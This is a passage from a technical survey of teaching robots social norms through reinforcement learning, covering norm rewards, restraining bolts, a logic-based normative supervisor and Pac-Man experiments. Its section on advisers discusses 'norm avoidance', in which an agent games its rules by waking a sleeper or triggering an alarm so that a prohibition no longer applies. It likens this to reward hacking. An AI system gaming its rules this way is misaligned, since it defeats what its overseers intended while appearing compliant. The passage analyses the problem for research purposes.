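Once the norms are grounded, the monitor can determine the status of each one from the robot's trajectory. The simplest reward scheme gives the robot a single reward of 1 once it has fulfilled every norm and deducts a tiny amount for each time step. With this scheme, Robby learned to buy the battery in a simulated shop with three items for sale. With 13 items, only one of ten training runs succeeded, because the robot receives no positive feedback until it happens to do everything correctly in a single episode.

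Tomic and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. The first was to reduce the robot's input. Robby senses its surroundings with seven rays, and fully describing everything they hit, plus some facts about the robot itself, takes 162 numbers. An abstract policy receives details only about objects that the grounding mentions. For any other object, it receives only a signal that something is there. This reduces the input to 39 numbers, and almost all the training runs with 13 items then succeeded.

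An abstract policy can also work with a new grounding without retraining. When the researchers changed the goods from the battery to the drill, Robby found the drill, picked it up and went to the register. They then gave the policy to Forky, which moves at half Robby's speed in a larger yard, where the boxes move on a conveyor belt and are sometimes absent. In most episodes Forky took the right box to the hatch. A further 200,000 steps of training in the yard did not improve the policy, and its reward began to decline. A robot trained from scratch in the yard had learned nothing of note after 4 million steps.

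This saves a striking amount of training, but the factory example shows that the transfer involves little of the norm's meaning. In the factory, "paying" means putting down a box at a hatch. The policy carried over the skill of fetching the marked object and then doing a second thing at a marked place, which works equally well for shopping and waste disposal.

The other remedy was to reward each norm separately. The group added an exit and two norms, to leave through the door and to pay before leaving. Fulfilling each of the five norms earned 0.2, and fulfilling all of them earned a further 1. Separate rewards can mislead a learner. A robot that takes the battery and walks straight out has stolen it, but still earns 0.4 for picking up the right goods and using the door. Behaving properly would earn almost 2, but a learner that has found the 0.4 may never look for more. Tomic and colleagues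 therefore stopped the separate rewards after any violation. A second version, which ended the episode at once, worked slightly better. With these rewards, even robots that perceived the full shop made steady progress, though not every run came close to the best policy within 4 million steps. Combining separate rewards with abstract policies gave the best results. It also worked for two robots learning at the same time, a buyer and a seller who had to make and accept the payment at the same moment.

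The norm about order needs memory, as the knocking norm did. Robby's inputs provide this memory by showing whether it has already carried out each behaviour and whether it is holding something. A programmer chose these state variables by hand.

Despite the title, Robby has no incentive to steal in the experiments. It earns no reward for having a battery, and its entire task is to fulfill norms. The experiments show that a robot can learn a lawful sequence of actions from norm rewards, which is already difficult, but they do not show what happens when a separate task reward favors breaking the norms.

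### Penalties for unusual behaviour

Task rewards do pull the other way in Wu and Lin (2017), *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They wanted to spare designers the work of listing norms at all. Their method, ethics shaping, relies on the assumption that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever the person is trying to achieve. A program therefore collects records of people going about all sorts of business, estimates how often people choose each action in each state, and compares these frequencies with the robot's. (Inferring explicit norms from such records is a different problem, and a later section covers it.)

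Let $\pi(a\mid s)$ be the probability that the robot chooses action $a$ in state $s$, and $h(a\mid s)$ the probability that a person does. The extra reward is

$$H(s,a)=\begin{cases}-c_n D(s) & \text{if } \pi(a\mid s)>h(a\mid s) \text{ and } h(a\mid s)<\tau_n\\ \;\;\,c_p D(s) & \text{if } \pi(a\mid s)<h(a\mid s) \text{ and } h(a\mid s)>\tau_p\\ \;\;\,0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $\tau_n$ is close to 0 and $\tau_p$ is high, so the robot loses reward for things people hardly ever do and gains it for things they nearly always do. The designer sets the weights $c_n$ and $c_p$. $D(s)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical.

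Suppose people at the bedroom door enter 2% of the time and the robot enters 90% of the time. The divergence is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.02) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.98) ≈ 3.2, and with $c_n$ at 1 the robot loses 3.2 for each entry. Once the robot enters only 10% of the time, the divergence falls to about 0.08, so it loses almost nothing for each entry. Because the penalty shrinks as the robot starts to comply, a robot with a strong reason to enter may begin entering more often again.

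Wu and Lin tested the method on three simulated tasks. In one, a robot crosses a ten-by-ten room to fetch milk. It earns 20 for the milk and loses 1 for any other step. The room contains 16 babies, five of them crying, but they do not affect the task reward. There are 48,620 shortest routes, which differ only in which babies the robot tramples or comforts. With ethics shaping, the robot crossed fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones, and it learned the route about as fast as without shaping. In a driving task, a shaped agent hit significantly fewer injured cats without a significant change in collisions or total reward. In the third task, the shaped agent picked up more of the confused elderly people on the road but earned somewhat less driving reward.

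Wu and Lin also report that the milk-fetching robot comforted more babies than simulated people did. These people were random walkers programmed to follow the ethical rules 95% of the time, so the experiments confirm that shaping can recover rules from data generated with those rules. Real records would be harder to use, because people avoid actions for many reasons. Hardly anyone crawls under a bed, for example, and a cleaning robot that learned from human records could lose reward for doing so. Wu and Lin ask for data from people with varied goals to reduce such biases, which helps with habits specific to one activity but not with habits that nearly everyone shares and no norm requires.

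Norms can also change the table of action values directly, without changing the reward. In a norm-augmented Q-table, a program raises or lowers the entries for actions that a norm recommends or discourages, by an amount that depends on the norm's salience, or strength. The norms come from rules that another program extracted from earlier reinforcement learning. When the method's developers tested it in 2024, it improved learning only with norms that had been extracted beforehand and whose salience they had edited to absolute values. Norms with unstable salience showed the method's limits. One likely difficulty is that Q-learning reverses a one-time change to the table. If a program lowers the entry for entering the bedroom from 17 to 7 once, and the reward stays the same, a single visit with α at 0.5 brings the entry back up to 12. The program therefore has to keep intervening, or further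 visits will cancel the norm's effect.

### Restraining bolts

Wu and Lin's comparison covers one state at a time, so it cannot take into account whether the robot has already knocked. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, use rewards for norms that depend on the past. The name comes from *Star Wars*, where owners attach a restraining bolt to a droid to limit its actions. Their version is a separate program with its own sensors. It holds a set of formulas, each with a reward, written in a version of LTL for finite sequences. An automaton tracks each formula, much as one did for the knocking norm.

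The robot and the bolt can sense different things. Suppose the parcel robot has wheels, a map and an arm, but no microphone and no concept of a knock. The bolt has a microphone at the bedroom door. It sends the robot only a reward when one is due and the current state of the automaton, such as "not knocked". From these the robot can learn that raising its arm at the door in the "not knocked" state leads to better results than driving in.

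The bolt rewards compliance, and the timing of the reward matters. A robot that has not yet broken the knocking norm satisfies it at every step. If the robot received a reward of 2 per step for this and a penalty of 1 for each step taken, it would do best by never delivering the parcel. De Giacomo and colleagues address this with a special proposition that becomes true at the end of an episode, so that a formula can be written to give its reward only then. With a bonus of 10 on delivery, going in without knocking is worth 16, going round is worth 22 and knocking first is worth 24. The three options rank in the same order under a penalty of 10 for a violation.

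For the learner, a state is now a combination of its own state with the state of every automaton, so the learned policy has the form

$$Q_1\times Q_2\times\cdots\times Q_m\times S\;\to\;A$$

This is the product MDP again. The robot meets its states one at a time as it learns, so nobody has to write them all down, but the robot still has to learn what to do in them. The house with ten three-state automata from the previous section has up to 59 million states. With four moves in each, a real robot that took one step per second would need about seven and a half years to try every move in every state once. A simulator that ran 10,000 steps per second would need under seven hours, and learners that generalise between similar states can skip many of these trials. Even a single long formula can be a problem, because the size of its automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

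The central theorem in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* is that the robot can learn an optimal policy in this form without access to the features the bolt observes. The proof assumes that, given the robot's own state and the states of the automata, the features only the bolt can see do not help to predict what happens next. This condition does not hold in every house. Suppose only the bolt can detect a sleeper, and someone is asleep on half of the robot's trips. The automaton for the original bedroom norm always starts in "intact", so the robot receives the same signal whether or not someone is asleep. With the bonus of 10, crossing is worth 16 + 5 = 21 on average and going round is worth 22, so the robot always goes round. A robot that could see the sleeper would cross when the bed was empty and average 24. One of De Giacomo and colleagues' examples, a party robot that must not serve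 alcohol to minors but cannot perceive anyone's age, raises the same difficulty. The robot could learn from rewards which guests at one simulated party should not get wine, but this would not help it with other guests.

In practice the condition may matter less than it seems to. In the video game Breakout, the learner perceived its paddle and the ball but not the bricks that the ball bounced off. The bolt perceived the bricks and rewarded the learner for clearing the columns from left to right. An agent that could move and shoot learned to do this with 24 bricks in five minutes of training, and an agent that could only move learned to do it with 20 bricks in an hour. In a second test, a simulated toy robot on a five-by-seven grid learned to visit cells of seven colours in a prescribed order. De Giacomo and colleagues set the time limits to ensure that each run found a policy consistent with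 the formulas, so the runs show that learning is possible but provide little evidence about how often it fails.

They also say that setting the bolt's rewards requires knowing the order of magnitude of the robot's own rewards, but they treat the exact scaling as outside the paper's scope. The version for norms that Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan published in 2024 has the same tuning difficulty.

### Rewards based on measurements of people

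More recent work takes the content of the reward from experiments on human behaviour. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *RLSLM*, start from a psychological model of how people keep their distance when they walk past one another. The model surrounds each person with a field of discomfort that weakens with the square of the distance and is stronger in front of the person than behind. With the published parameters, a robot directly in front of somebody causes about 40% more discomfort than one at the same distance behind. At each step, the agent's reward is

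$$r=\text{progress}-1-\sigma\times\text{discomfort}$$

(The printed formula adds the last term, but the agents' behaviour shows that it works as a penalty.) A step straight towards the goal makes 1 unit of progress and uses 1 unit of energy, so walking directly through an empty room incurs no net penalty. Discomfort is at most 1 per person per step, and the group set σ to 0.5. A sideways step that makes no progress is therefore penalised as much as two steps that each cause one person the maximum discomfort.

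Thirty students and staff members wore virtual-reality headsets and took the place of one person in the scene while a virtual agent walked past. They rated 49 usable scenes, each with paths from three methods. The paths from RLSLM received a mean comfort rating of 4.21 out of 5, 1.12 higher than the better of two older rule-based methods. When the researchers removed the part of the field that depends on where a person is facing, the agent passed in front of the person in 23 of 42 test scenes, compared with 5 for the full model.

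Participants' ratings are better evidence than a designer's own opinion of the result, and they are rare in this field. These ratings still have limits. The people in the scenes stood still and the agent followed a path computed in advance, so nobody could step aside or hesitate. Kou and colleagues also trained separately for each type of scene, and the participants did not rate any other learned method.

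In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues studied people who do react. Their 96 participants played 3,456 rounds of a game in which a pedestrian and a car approach the same crossing and each tries to get over first without a collision. The researchers compared good rounds with bad ones and derived three principles: the outcome should become predictable early, one player should claim priority while the other yields, and both should recognise who has the advantage.

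They then trained two agents by reinforcement learning. One received rewards only for the task, including progress and a low risk of collision. The other received these rewards too, but it lost reward when the outcome stayed uncertain too long or when both players pushed forward or both held back, and gained reward when the players' joint prospects improved. The third principle, about advantage, has no separate term in this reward. During training, the mean probability of a collision settled at about 0.15 for the task-only agent and about 0.05 for the agent with norm rewards. In a tournament of ten policies, with 1,000 games per pair, the agent with norm rewards had the highest average score, and pairs that included it also scored highest on average.

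The two agents that Yang and colleagues compare differ in more than their norm rewards, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the norms, although they write that it does. The penalty for collision risk was 0.030 in the agent with norm rewards and 0.015 in the other, and the weight on progress was 0.025 instead of 0.035. An agent penalized twice as much for collision risk and rewarded less for progress should collide less, with or without social norms. A third agent with the new weights and no norm terms would have shown how much the norms contributed. The opponents in training and in the tournament were also other programs. The headline results, a nearly fourfold higher score than the baseline and a 43% advantage over pairs of humans, come from games that people played against some of the group's other agents. Those agents were trained without norm rewards, by imitating language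 models that had received the principles as written instructions.

### What the total hides

Suppose the parcel robot reports a total reward of 6 for a trip. It may have gone through the bedroom in 4 steps and woken the sleeper (20 − 4 − 10), or taken a 14-step detour around a blocked corridor and disturbed nobody (20 − 14). The household would judge these trips very differently, but the learner ranks them equally, and anyone who inspects the learned values will find the same 6 for both. If several norms have penalties, the total also does not show which of them the robot broke.

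A robot that receives the same penalty for every violation also has no incentive to choose a lesser violation over a worse one. Neufeld describes this problem in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, where a theorem prover decides whether an action breaks the norms. It arises with contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when another duty is broken. Suppose the robot must stay out of the bedroom but must dim its lights if it does go in. In Neufeld's system, the duty to stay out overrides the duty to dim the lights, and the robot receives the same penalty for entering with dim lights as with bright ones. It therefore never learns to dim its lights when it enters. Neufeld suggests that grading penalties by how much of the norm system an action breaks might help, but leaves open whether an agent could learn such cases from rewards alone.

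Some of the lost information is easy to keep. The monitor has to identify the violated norm to impose the penalty, so it can record the norm before the penalty goes into the sum. With restraining bolts, the robot also receives the state of each automaton, and a technician can read off which one is in "violated". Such a log would distinguish the two trips worth 6, but it would not show whether the robot entered the bedroom because it slipped, because it had not yet learned about the penalty, or because it had learned about it and found the shortcut worth the penalty. To separate these cases, the designer needs to know what the robot expected to lose under each norm when it acted. A single table of summed values does not contain this information, but multi-objective methods keep it by estimating each objective separately. These methods are discussed further in the section on weighing norms.

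The sum also makes a norm hard to withdraw. When the night-shift worker moves out, the household switches off the monitor, but the robot's estimate for entering the bedroom stays at 9.5. From the starting position, the way round is worth 12 and the trip to the bedroom door only 10, so the robot keeps taking the long way and, like the agents that overestimated the chance of detection, never corrects its estimate. To update a planner, someone would only have to delete one penalty and rerun the calculation, whereas the learner has to start exploring the bedroom again.

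## A separate reasoner that advises the learning agent

A household can withdraw a norm more easily if the norm never affected the robot's rewards. The design in this section keeps the norms in a separate program. At every step, the program receives a description of the situation and the robot's possible actions, and it returns the actions that comply. The robot then chooses among these using its own value estimates. When the night-shift worker moves out, the household deletes one rule. The robot still has its old estimate of 17 for entering the bedroom, so it takes the short route on its next trip.

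### Blocking and triggering actions

*Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2013) describes an early program of this kind, which works on top of whatever method an agent already uses to choose its actions. Its example is a search-and-rescue robot that joins a different team on each deployment. One team requires its robots to report that they have surveyed a room before they move to another. The robot's own program never sends reports, so only blocking the move would leave the robot stuck in the first room. The added program therefore blocks actions that break a norm and can also trigger actions that a norm requires.

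The norms are written in a fragment of LTL that the mechanism can check one step at a time. For the parcel robot's knocking norm, the mechanism would store a marker meaning "still waiting for the knock". While the marker is present, the robot must not enter, and at each step either the robot knocks or the marker stays. The marker serves the same purpose as the automaton state "not knocked".

If every available action would break a norm, the 2013 mechanism stops the agent. *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015), by the same group, explains why this is unsatisfactory. A patient's family wants a care robot to leave the room as soon as they come in, and a physician wants it to hold a device as soon as she asks. If the family comes in just as the physician asks, the robot stops. It has taken no forbidden action, which the paper calls weak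 compliance, but it has failed both the family and the physician. Strong compliance requires an endless run in which every step satisfies the norms, so a robot that stops does not achieve it.

The group proved that some sets of norms allow any agent to comply strongly. Norms that only prohibit actions are safe in this sense, because the agent can always wait. Obligations are safe if no two apply at once and the agent can perform the required action whenever one applies. Norms of the form "this before that" are safe too, although a robot could satisfy the knocking norm by waiting at the door forever.

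### The normative supervisor

Neufeld, Bartocci, Ciabattoni and Governatori introduced the normative supervisor in 2021 for agents trained by reinforcement learning. The fullest description is by Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic. "Deontic" means that the logic deals with obligations, and "defeasible" means that a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. It has three types of rule:

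- A strict rule (→) always leads to its conclusion.
- A defeasible rule (⇒) leads to its conclusion unless there is evidence against it.
- A defeater (⇝) blocks a conclusion but does not establish one.

The subscript C marks rules about what is the case, and O marks rules about what ought to be the case. Part of the household's rule book could then be

$$dozing \rightarrow_C asleep,\qquad asleep \Rightarrow_O \neg enter,\qquad alarm \rightsquigarrow_O enter$$

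The first rule counts a person dozing over a book as asleep. The second prohibits entering while someone sleeps; a prohibition is an obligation not to do something. The third permits entering when the smoke alarm sounds, which blocks the prohibition but does not oblige the robot to go in. If two rules lead to opposite obligations, the designer can rank one above the other.

At each step, the supervisor does the following:

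1. It translates the labels of the current state into facts, and treats every missing label as a negative fact. At the bedroom door, the facts might be that someone is dozing and that the alarm is not sounding.
2. It adds the norms, along with rules stating that performing one action counts as not performing any other.
3. It runs a theorem prover called SPINdle, which derives what follows. Here it derives that someone is asleep and that the robot ought not to enter. If the alarm were sounding, it would not derive the prohibition.
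4. It removes the forbidden actions and returns the rest.

If $A_N(s)$ is the set of actions that the supervisor returns in state $s$, the robot's policy becomes

$$\pi_N(s)\in\arg\max_{a\in A_N(s)}Q(s,a)$$

The supervisor uses only the present state, so it does not need transition probabilities, but it can apply the knocking norm only if one of the facts records whether the robot has knocked. The prover logs whether it applied, defeated or discarded each rule, so a technician can see which norm ruled out an action.

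Norms about abstract duties require an extra rule. Suppose the household forbids disturbing people, and vacuuming counts as disturbing them. The first version of the supervisor removes an action only if the prover derives a prohibition of that specific action, and the prover cannot derive a prohibition of vacuuming from these two rules alone. Neufeld therefore adds a rule that if the robot ought not to disturb anyone, it ought not to vacuum.

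Linking rules fail when the robot can fulfill an obligation in more than one way. Suppose it ought to announce a visitor, and both ringing a chime and sending a message count as announcing. Rules that extend the obligation to each action make both obligatory. Since the robot can do only one thing at a time, each obligation forbids the other action. A second version of the supervisor avoids this by assuming each action in turn and checking whether any obligation would remain unfulfilled. This version can handle more kinds of norms but must run the prover more often.

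### Choosing the least bad action

If no action complies, the supervisor scores every action. For each one, it temporarily assumes that the robot is obliged to perform it, runs the prover again, and subtracts the number of defeated rules from the number of applied ones. It returns the actions with the highest score. Neufeld compares this to a principle of economy that Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher, discussed for conflicts between commands in the Vedas. Under this principle, the norm that conflicts with the fewest others takes precedence.

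Scoring lets the supervisor handle the duty to dim the lights on entering the forbidden bedroom, which the robot could not learn from equal penalties. If the robot can only enter with dim lights or bright ones, entering with dim lights conflicts with one rule and entering with bright lights conflicts with two, so the supervisor returns the option with dim lights.

However, counting broken rules is a crude way to measure harm. If a household has one rule against waking people and three about protecting the hall carpet, a robot that must break either the first rule or the other three will wake the sleeper. Merging the three carpet rules into one could change its choice, even though the household's wishes would be the same.

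### Pac-Man and the ghosts

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* tests the supervisor during and after training in a small version of the video game Pac-Man. The player tries to eat 11 food pellets on a five-by-three grid while a ghost wanders at random. Winning earns 500 points, being caught by the ghost loses 500, and each step loses 1. A power pellet turns the ghost blue, and the player can then eat the ghost for 200 points.

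The only duty is to be benevolent. Other rules define eating a person as not benevolent and eating a blue ghost as eating a person, so the prover must derive which moves the duty forbids. During training, the supervisor penalizes the agent whenever it chooses a forbidden action. The agent learns separate values for the game and for compliance, which it combines as described in the section on weighing norms. After training, the supervisor can also filter the agent's actions. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games.

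| Penalties in training | Filter in test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Yes | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| No | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Penalties alone prevented about five sixths of the ghost-eating. The filter alone prevented all of it, but the agent lost most of its points. Using both gave the best result, with one ghost eaten in 1,000 games. That ghost was eaten by accident, when the player collided with it just as the player ate the power pellet.

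The parcel robot shows why the filter alone can do so much damage. Before the night-shift worker moved in, the robot had learned to value entering the bedroom at 17 and going round at 11. Suppose it can also wait. Waiting loses 1 and leaves the robot at the same door, where it expects 17 on the next step, so waiting is worth 16. When the supervisor removes "enter", the robot waits at every step until the sleeper wakes, because its values do not account for the supervisor refusing again. The Pac-Man agent had likewise learned to expect 200 points for a ghost that it could no longer eat, which probably explains much of its poor score.

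In the table, the agent with both forms of supervision scored slightly more than the unrestricted agent. This is odd, because the unrestricted agent could have played the same way and was also free to eat ghosts. It had therefore probably not found its best policy in 9,000 games. The comparison shows that supervision can greatly reduce violations with little or no loss of points, but it is weak evidence that supervision improves play.

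Neufeld also tried removing forbidden actions during training instead of penalising them. This worked under ideal conditions. But when agents could reach situations with no compliant action, or met other borderline cases, it either had no useful effect or helped them learn violations that the supervisor did not detect. The accident with the power pellet suggests how this could happen. The supervisor checks the move before the ghost turns blue, so an agent that earns 200 points for the collision could learn to repeat it.

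### Reasoning time and short-sightedness

The prover's running time grows in proportion to the number of facts and rules. A tenth norm therefore gives the supervisor a few more rules to process, whereas a tenth automaton would multiply the number of states in a product MDP. The supervisor also generates definitions only when they are relevant. In Pac-Man, it defines which cells are next to the player only for the player's current position. The number of rules that limit the robot to one action at a time grows faster than the number of actions. Four actions need 12 rules, and 100 actions need 9,900.

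The first version of the supervisor runs the prover once per step if at least one action complies with the norms. If none does, it runs the prover again for each action. If each run took 10 milliseconds, a robot with four actions would usually wait 10 milliseconds per step, or 50 when every action breaks a norm. Nobody in a house would notice these delays, but a million training steps would require almost three hours of reasoning unless the program stored and reused its answers.

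The more serious drawback is that the supervisor does not look ahead. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* gives the example of a car whose road runs into private property. The supervisor doesn't forbid the car from continuing until it reaches the property, so the car has to turn back, although it could have taken another road from the beginning.

The consequence can be worse than a detour. Suppose the parcel robot can take a passage whose door locks behind it. The passage leads to the delivery point in 6 steps, but its only exits are through a bedroom where someone is asleep and a nursery that robots must not enter. Using either exit breaks a norm. Entering the passage doesn't, so the supervisor allows it. The robot chooses the passage, worth 14, over the longer route, worth 12, and then has to break one of the two norms. A planner with a penalty of 10 for either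 violation would have valued the passage at 4 and taken the longer route.

A supervisor that looked ahead would need a model of what each action leads to. With four actions, there are 4,096 possible sequences of six steps. Checking only the final step of each sequence, at 10 milliseconds per check, would take 41 seconds, even if no action ever failed. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues chose a mechanism that considers only the current state because it needs less computation, and they accept that it cannot always prevent conflicts.

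Penalizing violations during training partly solves this problem. After a few trips through the passage, the learner's value estimate for entering it includes the penalty for the violation at the end. The learner can then avoid the passage without the supervisor having to look ahead, but it has to break the norms in training first.

Another solution is a shield, a program that uses a simplified model to calculate how likely each action is to lead to a violation later, and blocks the risky ones. A shield can keep the robot out of the passage on its first trip, but someone has to supply the model, and the shields Neufeld discusses take rules written as LTL formulas.

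### Exceptions, permissions and duties after a violation

Neufeld argues that LTL is a poor language for norms, partly because an obligation does not become false when somebody breaks it, but the LTL formula for it does. For example, if the household writes "the robot ought to stay out of the bedroom" as G¬*in*, "the robot is never in the bedroom", the formula becomes false when the robot enters.

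Neufeld goes further and argues that no LTL operator can stand for "ought". Suppose one could, so that its formulas were true of exactly the sequences that comply with the norm. A sequence in which the robot stays out of the bedroom complies with the obligation to stay out. The negation of this obligation is a permission to enter, which nobody can violate, so the sequence complies with the negation too. The formula and its negation would then both be true of the same sequence, which is impossible.

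Exceptions cause a more practical problem. To add the smoke alarm to the bedroom norm, the designer has to change G(*asleep* → ¬*in*) to

$$\mathsf{G}\big((asleep\land\neg alarm)\rightarrow\neg in\big)$$

and rebuild whatever automaton the planner uses. Every further exception requires another rewrite, while in defeasible deontic logic the designer adds a rule and leaves the others alone.

Permissions that depend on other permissions are harder still. In an example that Neufeld takes from a 2015 paper by Governatori, permission to do one thing brings permission to do another. A household version could be that a robot permitted to enter the bedroom may also switch on the light there. LTL has no operator for permission, and Governatori tried using F, "eventually". The norm then becomes F*enter* → F*light*, which turns the permission into a duty, because any robot that ever enters the bedroom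 must switch on the light at some point.

A reply published in 2018 showed that LTL formulas can nevertheless describe all the compliant behaviour in Governatori's example. According to Neufeld, the two sides disagree about what it means to represent a norm. Governatori wanted formulas that express the rules themselves. He had already noted that somebody could work out the compliant sequences first and describe those, but he objected that the real normative reasoning would then happen before anyone wrote the formula.

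Neufeld automates this preparation for some sets of norms. A program goes through every combination of basic propositions, has the prover check whether it breaks a norm, and writes a formula that excludes the combinations that do. Take a norm to save electricity in empty rooms, with a definition that having the lights off counts as saving electricity. Of the four combinations of lights on or off and room empty or occupied, only one breaks the norm, so the result is

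$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg(on\land empty)$$

The program needs to run only once, before training, but the number of combinations doubles with each added proposition, and 20 propositions give more than a million. The formula also no longer contains the goal of saving electricity, so a technician who reads it cannot tell why the household wants the lights off.

The translation describes actions imprecisely because these formulas refer only to states. Suppose a norm requires a driver to sound the horn when an oncoming car swerves into the lane. The program has to describe sounding the horn by its effect, which is that the other car is swerving now and will not be at the next step. This description also fits cases where the other driver corrects course unprompted, and it doesn't fit cases where the other driver ignores the horn.

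The compiled formulas do worst with contrary-to-duty obligations, such as the one to dim the lights. Neufeld illustrates this with a simulated merchant who gathers wood and ore and takes them to market. The merchant ought to stay out of dangerous areas, but if it is in one, it ought to negotiate with the bandits there. Unloading its goods as a bribe counts as negotiating. The merchant has to cross one dangerous area but can avoid another, so the sensible course is to bribe the bandits in the first and stay out of the second.

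A formula for full compliance forbids all dangerous areas, so the merchant cannot leave the area around its home. The duty to negotiate has no effect, because it never applies. A formula that accepts either duty lets the merchant enter danger whenever it pays the bribe, and its best route then crosses both areas. Neither formula produces the sensible course, since LTL divides routes into those that satisfy a formula and those that do not. (Neufeld worked out these routes by hand and did not train an agent on them.)

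This last objection applies to LTL on its own and is weaker against the violation costs of Kasenberg and Scheutz, which measure how much a route breaks each norm. If both of the merchant's duties have a weight of 5 and each area takes one step to cross, crossing one area and paying the bribe has a violation cost of 5. The violation cost is 10 for crossing one area without paying, and also for crossing both and paying each time. The merchant therefore takes the sensible course if it loses less than 5 by avoiding the second area. With their method, the designer must still write every exception into the formulas. The supervisor handles exceptions well, but someone has to add a fact for everything it needs to remember.

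### Advisers and norm avoidance

A supervisor with one set of norms and one ranking suits a household that agrees on both. In the thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) considers several stakeholders who may disagree, such as a robot's user, its manufacturer and the police. In the proposed architecture, π-NoCCHIO, software advisers represent the stakeholders by giving arguments for and against applying a norm in the current context.

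One argument can defeat another. For the bedroom norm, "the smoke alarm is sounding" defeats the prohibition on entering, but "the household is testing the alarm" defeats that argument and restores the prohibition. A symbolic reasoning program determines which norms apply, and the agent uses reinforcement learning to adapt its behaviour to them. Writing all the arguments by hand would be laborious, so the thesis also includes a method for extracting them from data.

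Alcaraz tested the architecture in several versions of a simulated taxi environment, tracking the agent's reward and number of violations during training. The tests used two rules for putting compliance ahead of the task (covered in the section on weighing norms). The thesis uses prohibitions on speeding and on stopping in the road as its running example.

Counting violations does not reveal every problem. While developing the system, Alcaraz identified norm avoidance, in which an agent exploits the norms by getting into a situation where they do not apply. The thesis likens this to reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way its designer did not intend.

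Suppose the parcel robot has a horn. It drives to the bedroom door, sounds the horn, wakes the sleeper and goes through. Nobody is asleep when it enters, so it breaks no norm. The trip takes 5 steps and is worth 15, while the way round is worth only 12. A robot that learns from penalties would discover this trick and keep using it, and the supervisor would approve every step. The household could add a norm against waking people, but it would have to foresee each such trick separately. Norms with many exceptions allow more of these tricks, because an agent may be able to bring about the exception itself, for example by setting off the smoke alarm.

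Avoidance is difficult to define because the same actions can have an innocent purpose. If the robot's second task is to wake the patient for her medicine, it has a good reason to sound the horn, and nobody would object if it then took the shorter route. Alcaraz's tests of possible remedies vary whether the agent or something external defeats the norm, whether a fully compliant path to the goal exists, and whether a second goal forces the agent into the state that defeats the norm. A supervisor that has access only to the present state cannot distinguish these cases, because in all of them the sleeper is awake by the time the robot reaches the bed.

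## Where the norms come from

The planners, learners and supervisors described so far apply norms already written in a form a program can check. People in a household rarely express their wishes that way. A designer can translate the wishes by hand, survey people about what they expect of a robot, or have a program infer the norms from behaviour or text.

### Turning a sentence into a norm

"Do not disturb a sleeping person" leaves the designer with at least five decisions, and each can change what the robot may do.

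| Decision | One reading | Another reading | Case in which they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as disturbing | Entering the room | Waking the person | The robot crosses the room silently |
| When the norm starts to apply | At ten in the evening | When the person falls asleep | A night-shift worker sleeps at noon |
| When it stops applying | When the person wakes | When the person gets up | Someone wakes at three and wants to doze off again |
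| Exceptions | Only a smoke alarm | Also a wake-up time the sleeper has requested | The sleeper has a train to catch |
| Addressee | The parcel robot | Every robot in the house | Another robot vacuums beside the bed |

With two readings for each of the five decisions, the sentence can stand for 2⁵ = 32 different norms. In the first decision, if entering counts as disturbing, the usual penalty of 10 reduces the value of crossing the bedroom to 6, so the parcel robot goes round for 12. If only waking the sleeper counts, the designer also has to estimate the probability $p$ that a crossing does so. Crossing is then worth 16 − 10$p$. At $p$ = 0.3 that is 13, so the robot still goes through the bedroom.

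The designer also needs predicates, properties a program can check as true or false, such as "asleep". Each one depends on a sensor or another program. If the bed sensor misses one sleeper in ten, even a robot with an optimal policy will treat one occupied bedroom in ten as empty.

The formal definition of a norm may not cover every decision. Krishnamoorthy describes norms as having an addressee and a beneficiary, meaning everyone who gains or suffers from what the addressee does. His eight-part definition includes when a norm starts and stops applying, but has no entry for the addressee or the beneficiary. The addressee is always the robot, so the definition doesn't need to name one unless a household has two robots with different duties.

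### What people expect in different settings

In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (2017), Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle describe two online experiments on how much norms depend on the setting. In the first, 100 participants looked at pictures of four ordinary scenes, such as a library, a jogging path or a boardroom, and typed in actions that people there are allowed, forbidden or supposed to do. For each scene and type of norm, the researchers selected the seven actions mentioned most often. In the second experiment, 360 participants judged 14 actions per scene, seven from that scene's own list and seven from the lists for other scenes.

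The lists for the eight scenes hardly overlapped. Of the top prescribed actions, 95% appeared for only one scene, as did 84% of the permitted ones. With seven actions per scene, that is about 53 and 47 out of 56. The task may explain part of this, because someone looking at a library is likely to write "be quiet" and not "do not hit anyone", although both norms apply there.

Krishnamoorthy and colleagues cited these experiments to support modular normative MDPs. However, each scene had seven prescriptions and at least seven prohibitions, which fits poorly with their assumption that a robot rarely has to consider many norms at once.

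Sarathy and colleagues also built a learner that represents its belief in a norm as an interval between 0 and 1. The interval starts at [0, 1] because the learner has no evidence yet. Each piece of evidence moves both ends part of the way towards 1 if it supports the norm and towards 0 if it does not. If each piece moves the ends a tenth of the way, a "yes" answer gives [0.1, 1] and a "no" after it gives [0.09, 0.9]. The position of the interval reflects how many people endorse the norm, and its width reflects how much evidence the learner has.

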